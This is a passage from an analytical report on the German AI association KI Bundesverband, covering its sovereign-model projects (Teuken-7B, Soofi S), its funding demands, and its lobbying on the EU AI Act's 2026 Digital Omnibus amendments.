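The economics ministry signalled support in principle. In the Bundestag, the parliamentary group of the far-right AfD submitted written questions about the plan. In its March 2023 answer, *Initiative LEAM des Bundesverbandes Künstliche Intelligenz*, the federal government said it did not share the association's view that a lack of computing power acutely threatened digital sovereignty. It considered the €300 million figure plausible but promised nothing, because it was still reviewing the options, including the use of existing data centres. It also pointed to four AI service centres, which the research ministry was funding with €55 million until 2025.

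The two sides meant different things by sovereignty. The government wanted Germany to be able to act for itself within open markets, and explicitly rejected self-sufficiency. By that standard, German companies could use American models as long as they had alternatives, and the government named Luminous as one. But it admitted that it did not know how much German companies relied on American models, or why.

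In August 2023 the research ministry made computing infrastructure that startups could use one of its goals. The KI Bundesverband (2023) welcomed this but complained that the government had spent only €1.28 billion of the €5 billion announced for its AI strategy. In March the government had put the total at €3.5 billion, but even on that figure most of the money was unspent.

By 2025 the association was asking for much less. Its joint paper with eco for the new federal government, *Ein KI-Ökosystem für Deutschlands Wettbewerbsfähigkeit*, proposed €150 million over four years, 90% of it from structural aid for the Rhineland coal region. The plan was to develop a European base model, then set up a Center for Sovereign AI to manage such work, and finally run larger projects with EU, federal and industry money.

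### Teuken-7B and Soofi S

The economics ministry did fund research on models, including about €14 million for OpenGPT-X, which began in January 2022, a year before the feasibility study appeared. The association was one of ten partners, along with Aleph Alpha, two Fraunhofer institutes and the broadcaster WDR. In early 2023 the partners were training a model with 12 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns. In November 2024 they released Teuken-7B, which has 7 billion. GPT-3, the model that had prompted LEAM four years earlier, had 175 billion. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Multilingual und Open Source* (2024), the partners trained Teuken-7B on all 24 official EU languages, and about half of its data was not in English. Companies may use one of its two versions commercially.

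The association coordinates the next project, Soofi (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models), which started in September 2025. heise online's *Soofi* reported that the economics ministry was providing €20 million until July 2026 to six research institutions and two startups, Merantix Momentum and ellamind. Bienert is the programme manager and also heads LEAM GmbH, through which he runs the Center for Sovereign AI, according to Rise of AI's *Jörg Bienert*.

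At the launch, the KI Bundesverband (2025) announced an open model with 100 billion parameters and a reasoning model based on it. Leibniz University Hannover hired Deutsche Telekom to provide the computing. Langkamp's *European sovereignty* values the contract at tens of millions of euros. The computing capacity therefore came from a private company rather than from a dedicated centre, as the association had wanted.

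The first model, Soofi S, is smaller than the one announced. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team trained it in Munich between 24 March and 13 May 2026, using up to 512 GPUs and about 27 trillion tokens of text and code. It has 31.6 billion parameters but uses only 3.2 billion of them for each token, which reduces the computing power needed to run it. The team used the unchanged design of an open model from the American chipmaker Nvidia so that existing software could run Soofi S immediately.

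In their own tests, the developers compared Soofi S with 15 other open models. It performed about as well as conventional models with 14 to 27 billion parameters, and better overall than the other European models in the comparison. The training data was public, which allowed outsiders to find that it contained reworded questions from GPQA, a science test on which the team had evaluated the model. The consortium documented the error in July, and the team's overall scores now leave GPQA out, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S* (2026).

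The release is still partial. The project offers the weights (the trained parameters) on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but users must accept access conditions during the test phase, according to the web version of *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. In July 2026, Deutschlandfunk's *Deutscher KI-Chatbot "Soofi" soll bald an den Start gehen* reported that a chatbot would go online within weeks. The 100-billion-parameter model has not appeared, and Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi* describes larger models as a future step.

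### The current funding demands

The association's other funding demands are meant to help startups find customers, computing power and capital. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), its lobby-register entry of June 2026, includes five:

- **AI vouchers:** public money that reduces the risk for mid-sized firms when they test and introduce AI products.
- **The state as anchor customer:** centrally coordinated purchasing, and new laws that let authorities award contracts specifically to German AI companies.
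- **Research computers:** simple digital procedures through which companies can use publicly funded machines now largely reserved for research.
- **Deutschland-Stack:** German AI models and secure cloud services in the common technical platform that the government plans.
- **Venture capital:** larger public programmes for startups, a Deutschlandfonds (a national investment fund), and incentives for institutional investors.

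The government has partly met two of these demands. The four AI service centres opened some computing power to companies, and the coalition agreement promises a Deutschland-Stack, though the association is still asking for it to include German models. In June 2026 the association's list still included the vouchers, the purchasing rules and the venture capital measures.

The feasibility study proposed a voucher for startups to buy computing time, but the current version would go to the startups' customers. This is probably the better design for the members, since a startup with paying customers can buy its own computing time. The procurement demand has a legal problem because EU law generally forbids authorities to favour domestic bidders over those from other member states, and a German law cannot change that. A preference for European companies would also fit better with a campaign for European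 models.

### Does Germany need its own models?

In mid-June 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model from the American company Anthropic, and companies outside the United States lost it overnight. In Ermisch's *AI made in Germany* (2026), Bienert called this a wake-up call and added that customers of American providers also have to accept their prices and store sensitive data in external data centres. The association had warned in 2023 that nobody guaranteed lasting access to foreign models.

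But Soofi S is no replacement for Fable 5. Droste and colleagues compared it only with other open models, mostly of modest size. During a block, an authority that uses AI to search its files could keep working with Soofi S, but the model would not be enough for a software company that needs the strongest one available.

This is partly because OpenGPT-X and Soofi together received about €34 million, while the large American technology companies invest billions. A counterargument is that catching up costs much less than leading. Soofi S supports this, since its team got good results from a published design in seven weeks of training. The feasibility study's researchers had expected copying to become easier and each new generation of models to need more computing power. A few tens of millions of euros can therefore pay for a usable fallback, but even the €400 million once planned for LEAM would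 not have paid for a competitor to the leading laboratories.

It also would not have ended the dependence on American suppliers. Soofi S relies on Nvidia for its design, chips and training software. An American export ban could prevent the development of the next model, although it could not disable a model that companies have already downloaded.

A second objection is that companies can already download open-weight models from the French developer Mistral or the Chinese developer DeepSeek and run them on their own servers. Their data then stays in house, and no government can switch the models off. Bienert replies that these developers do not disclose their training data, so users of DeepSeek cannot know what it censors, whereas "we publish the data that would be needed to recreate the model".

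That is somewhat exaggerated, because Droste and colleagues release only summary statistics for commercially licensed sources. Soofi S also has fully open rivals in the American Olmo 3 and the Swiss Apertus. Its advantage over them is that it scores higher, including in German, which is useful but a much smaller claim than sovereignty.

The association's better argument is about skills and ownership. Mistral and DeepSeek could stop publishing their weights, and Germany would then need people who know how to train a model. Private companies may not keep that ability under German control. The government named Aleph Alpha's Luminous as an alternative in 2023, but the company has since agreed to form a transatlantic company with Canada's Cohere (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, *Aleph Alpha*, 2026). Public funding for an open model keeps the model and some of the expertise available whatever happens to one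 company.

The association also has its own interest in public funding for models. It lobbied for the funding, wrote the study that supported it, and then took part in the funded projects. Merantix Momentum worked on both the study and Soofi, and Rothe now chairs the association. In the association's defence, anyone may use the finished models, including companies that are not members. But the association was assessing its own plan, at the ministry's request, and sent 94% of its questionnaires to its own members, so the study is weak evidence that German industry as a whole needed LEAM.

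The project also gives the association a direct stake in the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. By the usual rule of thumb, training Soofi S took about 6 × (3.2 × 10^9) × (2.7 × 10^13) = 5.2 × 10^23 operations, around a twentieth of the threshold. A model that used 100 billion parameters for every token, trained on the same amount of data, would exceed it, at 1.6 × 10^25 operations. The association could therefore be asking the EU to delete a rule that would apply to its own project, depending on the design of the larger model.

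## Implementation, postponement and the 2026 amendments, 2024 to 2026

The Council gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024. In the KI Bundesverband's press statement that day, *Annahme des AI Acts durch den Rat der Europäischen Union* (2024), Abbou warned that differing national interpretations would harm Europe's AI companies. The association now turned to who would enforce the Act, how companies could prove compliance, and when the duties would start.

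### Supervision and testing in Germany

Board member Robert Kilian had testified on these questions in the Bundestag six days earlier. In *Nationale Spielräume bei der Umsetzung des europäischen Gesetzes über Künstliche Intelligenz*, Kilian (2024) advised Germany to give supervision to an existing federal authority, because the Act's twelve-month deadline for appointing one was too short to build a new agency. He recommended that the financial regulator BaFin oversee credit scoring, since it already supervises the banks that use such models. The German states normally enforce product law, so he suggested a treaty between them to secure federal coordination.

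Members of the Bundestag also asked whether Germany should use its leeway to set stricter rules on AI at work and on biometric identification. Kilian advised against national additions and said that, on workers' rights, the government should instead try to influence the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems. This approach suits companies that sell across the EU but leaves German workers dependent on the Commission's decisions.

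Kilian signed the testimony as a board member and as chief executive of CertifAI, his AI testing company. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must carry out or commission a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. It was unclear whether this check had to include software tests or whether a review of the provider's risk management was enough. Kilian favoured tests, asked for public funding to help small firms with certification costs, and cited CertifAI's work for the federal digital ministry as useful groundwork.

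The argument for testing is good, since a review of paperwork cannot show whether hiring software ranks women lower. But compulsory tests would also bring business to CertifAI.

Germany missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing its authorities. The Bundestag scheduled its vote on the implementing bill for 11 June 2026, as Hausding (2026) reported in *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, then cleared the law. According to the TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, the law concentrates market surveillance at the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks. This matches Kilian's advice to use an existing authority. The TÜV-Verband, which represents testing companies, welcomed the choice and asked the government to build up the agency's capacity quickly.

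### The case for postponement

Most duties for Annex III systems, such as hiring software, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. If a company follows harmonised standards, the authorities presume that it complies with these duties. Otherwise it has to work out what the Act requires and defend its reading. Kilian had told the Bundestag that this often takes enormous amounts of time and outside advice.

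By autumn 2025 the standards were still unfinished. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), published on 14 October, argued that companies needed at least twelve months to apply the standards but would have only a couple, even if the standards were completed in early 2026. The Forum therefore asked the EU to delay both the duties and the penalties by 12 to 24 months, and asked for early access to near-final drafts. The industry federation BDI (2026) later asked for the full 24 months, because companies would depend on up to 35 standards.

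This is a good argument for giving companies about a year after the standards appear, but a weaker one for doing nothing until then, because a company does not need a standard to document its training data or decide who will oversee its system. The Forum attributed the twelve-month estimate to unnamed "previous studies".

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would start six months (Annex III) or twelve months (Annex I) after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, but no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. In the KI Bundesverband's *Digital Omnibus stärkt europäische KI-Unternehmen* (2025), Abbou called the draft a first ray of hope. Kilian welcomed the link between deadlines and standards, and saw many proposals from "our studies" of that year in the draft.

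The European AI Forum published *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025) a day later, quoting Abbou as its president. Much of the text is translated from the German release, and it credits the draft with meeting demands of the "AI Federal Association". The Forum also warned that the Parliament and Council had only about seven months to agree before the original deadline.

### The statement of March 2026

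The KI Bundesverband's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a 24-page statement of 13 March, goes through the proposal article by article. Its evidence on the compliance burden comes from *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a 2025 study that Hacker, Kilian and Costas wrote for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The association quoted an industrial AI company that had spent "enormous resources" on compliance without improving its product, and cited a legal technology firm that could not keep up with about a thousand pages of rules. It called these cases "representative, not exceptional", but two anonymous interviews cannot establish that.

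The association also said that "independent empirical research" supported its position on AI literacy, but gave no reference. Its statement cited only one study, the Bertelsmann study. If the association meant that study, the research was not independent, because a member of the association's board co-wrote it.

The association objected that companies cannot plan around a decision that the Commission may take at any time. It wanted fixed starting dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Although it called these dates "firm outer limits", it also wanted them to move automatically if the standards were late, which could have delayed the duties indefinitely. The Commission's proposal would have allowed the duties to start before those dates but not after them.

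An automatic rule would still be more predictable than the Commission's discretion, because everyone can see when a standard appears. But it would reward delay, because industry writes the standards and companies that wanted more time could get it by working slowly. Startups would have little say in this because, as Kilian had told the Bundestag, small firms are barely represented on the committees.

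**The systemic-risk threshold.** The association asked the EU to delete the threshold of 10^25 operations, repeating its 2023 objection to measuring models by computation. It argued that efficient models now match much larger ones, so the threshold can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. It said regulators should instead rely on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, such as a model's capabilities and reach. BDI wanted a more flexible threshold based on actual risk.

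The point about efficiency is right, but the Act already allows for it. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, a developer above it can argue that its model poses none, and the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Without a threshold, developers could not tell before training whether the extra duties would apply to them. The association complained about this kind of uncertainty elsewhere in the statement.

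The KI Bundesverband took no position on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 in this statement or in its November press release. The Code is a voluntary way for model developers to show that they meet the Act's duties on transparency, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety. The omission is surprising because the association coordinates the development of a language model. It discussed codes of practice only in general. It supported published evaluations of them and, for labelling AI-generated content, wanted binding rules only if a code demonstrably failed.

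A company that completes a regulatory sandbox gets a report it can use as evidence of compliance. The association wanted a presumption of conformity instead, so that the authorities would have to show that the system broke the rules. This would make participation more worthwhile. But Kilian had suggested in 2024 that regulators judge a sandbox team by how many companies complete the programme successfully. Together, the two proposals would give officials a reason to pass weak systems and oblige other authorities to presume that those systems were lawful.

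The association also asked for a period in which companies could correct a first offence before paying a fine, if they had acted in good faith and caused no harm. This is reasonable for a missing document, but it would be harder to apply to biased hiring software, because a company may not know whom its product has harmed until someone investigates.

Article 4 of the original Act, on AI literacy, required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The Commission proposed to move this responsibility to itself and the member states. The association welcomed the change to "a voluntary approach", which it said would remove the burden on companies. In the next paragraph, it contradicted itself by opposing the removal of the obligation and asking for exemptions and clearer guidance instead.

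**Fundamental rights assessment.** Before they use certain high-risk systems, public authorities and some companies, such as banks that score borrowers, must assess how the system could affect people's rights. BDI wanted to delete this duty because the GDPR already requires a data protection assessment covering practically the same concerns. The association wanted to keep the duty but let the data protection assessment replace it where the two matched. The association's version is better, because a system can discriminate without breaking data protection rules. Keeping the duty would also put relatively little burden on the association's members, since it falls on deployers and most members are providers.

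Two further demands came from different parts of the membership. For startups, the association wanted to stop large customers from using contracts to push their legal duties onto small suppliers. For corporate groups, it wanted a rule that sharing an AI system between subsidiaries does not count as putting it on the market. BDI also made the second demand. Three months later, the association announced its first corporate members.

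### Which law for AI in products?

Annex I of the AI Act divides EU product laws into two sections. AI that is a safety component of a product covered by Section A, such as a medical device or a lift, can fall directly under the Act's high-risk requirements. Most of the Act does not apply to products covered by Section B, which include cars, aircraft and trains. Instead, the EU must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for those sectors.

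BDI wanted to merge the two sections and apply the more flexible Section B approach to all products. It argued that nobody yet knew how the new AI standards would fit with existing product standards. It also said that the bodies that certify machinery and medical devices were already working at capacity, and that extra checks could delay products in industries where Europe leads. It therefore wanted legislators to add AI requirements to each product law gradually.

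The KI Bundesverband opposed this. Under Section A, a company can use the same quality management and documentation for several industries. Under Section B, the association expected fewer certification bodies to choose from, longer approval times and a different interpretation of terms such as "accuracy" in each sector. It also feared that companies would have to go through an authority even where good standards existed. It wanted specialist regulators to still check compliance where they have the expertise, but under the AI Act's rules.

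The two organisations were defending the interests of different kinds of company. A manufacturer of medical scanners has worked with one product law for years and would prefer to have the AI requirements included in it. A startup that supplies image recognition for scanners, lifts and toys would prefer to document its system once rather than separately under each product's law.

The association had changed its position. In 2021 it wanted AI to be regulated through sector law, and in 2023 it asked the EU to leave out products already covered by such law. As late as October 2025, the European AI Forum recommended handling Annex I duties through existing sector frameworks, a position close to BDI's.

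The association did not explain the change. One plausible reason is that sector law was an alternative to a general AI law in 2021, but by 2026 the general law existed, and moving products out of it would have meant new rules and more waiting. Common rules also suit companies that test AI for several industries, such as CertifAI. However, the association showed some confusion about the two sections, since elsewhere in the statement it placed medical devices in Section B, although they belong to Section A.

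### The agreement of May 2026

Negotiators expected to finish in late April, but the dispute over Annex I delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal on 7 May and moved only machinery to Section B. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028. For products that stay in Section A, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where equally strict product rules can limit individual AI Act duties.

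Bitkom (2026) called the deal a good signal for industrial AI but wanted medical devices and radio equipment to get the same solution as machinery. BDI had predicted in February that the normal legislative procedure would take too long, but the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, only six days before the original deadline.

| The association's demand | Law as adopted |
|---|---|
| Fixed dates for high-risk duties | Yes. 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
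| Automatic delay if standards are late | No |
| Delete the 10^25 threshold | No |
| Presumption of conformity after a sandbox | No |
| Let a data protection assessment replace the fundamental rights assessment | Partly. Deployers may reuse the relevant parts, but the separate duty remains |
| Keep and clarify the AI literacy duty | Yes. Companies must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee a particular level |
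| Keep Annex I Section A | Mostly. Only machinery moved |
| No registration of listed systems that a provider considers low-risk | No. Registration stays, in a simpler form |
| Easier use of sensitive data to detect bias | Partly. The permission now covers all AI systems, but only where "strictly necessary" |
| Relief for companies that have just outgrown small-firm status | Yes |
| Exempt AI shared within a corporate group | No |

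Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), a law firm's summary of the main changes, does not mention a correction period for first offences.

The fixed dates only partly solve the original problem. Legislators asked the Commission in the recitals, the explanatory part of the law, to have standards and guidance ready in good time, but nothing happens automatically if the Commission fails to do so. The Forum estimated that companies need twelve months to prepare, so they needed the standards by early December 2026 to be ready for the Annex III date. If the standards come later, the industry can make the same case for another delay.

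### Objections to the delay

*EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026), published by the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, described the deal as weakening the Act in industry's favour. Because of the delay, employers can use hiring software until December 2027 without the Act's checks on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply, but a rejected applicant rarely has the evidence to use them.

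For some products the exemption will last much longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly. According to the recitals, this also covers later copies of the same model. A company could therefore start selling hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without having to comply. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

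The KI Bundesverband supported this protection, arguing that imposing new rules on products companies had built in good faith would be unfair and would not improve safety. The fairness argument has some force for products from before 2024, but little for software launched three years after the Act was passed, when the requirements had already been published. The safety claim is wrong, because checking an old system for discrimination can protect applicants just as well as checking a new one. Many AI products change often enough to lose the exemption, but providers have an incentive to describe each change as minor.

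The Parliament's legal affairs committee wanted providers to keep registering listed systems that they had judged not to be high-risk. The association objected that providers must document that judgment anyway and show it to the authorities on request. The legislators were right to keep the requirement, because an authority can ask for the document only if it knows that the system exists, and the public register is the easiest way to find out.

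The association generally answered critics by saying that realistic deadlines do not lower standards, and that the EU should not weaken rights or protections "without clear justification". Its defence of the fundamental rights assessment and of Section A is consistent with this position. Its requests for less registration and looser limits on sensitive data are less consistent with it, though the association gave reasons for both.

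Other critics thought that the amendments did too little for companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes mostly cosmetic, because Brussels had only given itself more time. That is largely true of the high-risk requirements, which will be much the same in December 2027 as they would have been in August 2026. It is less true of the law as a whole, because legislators also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026.
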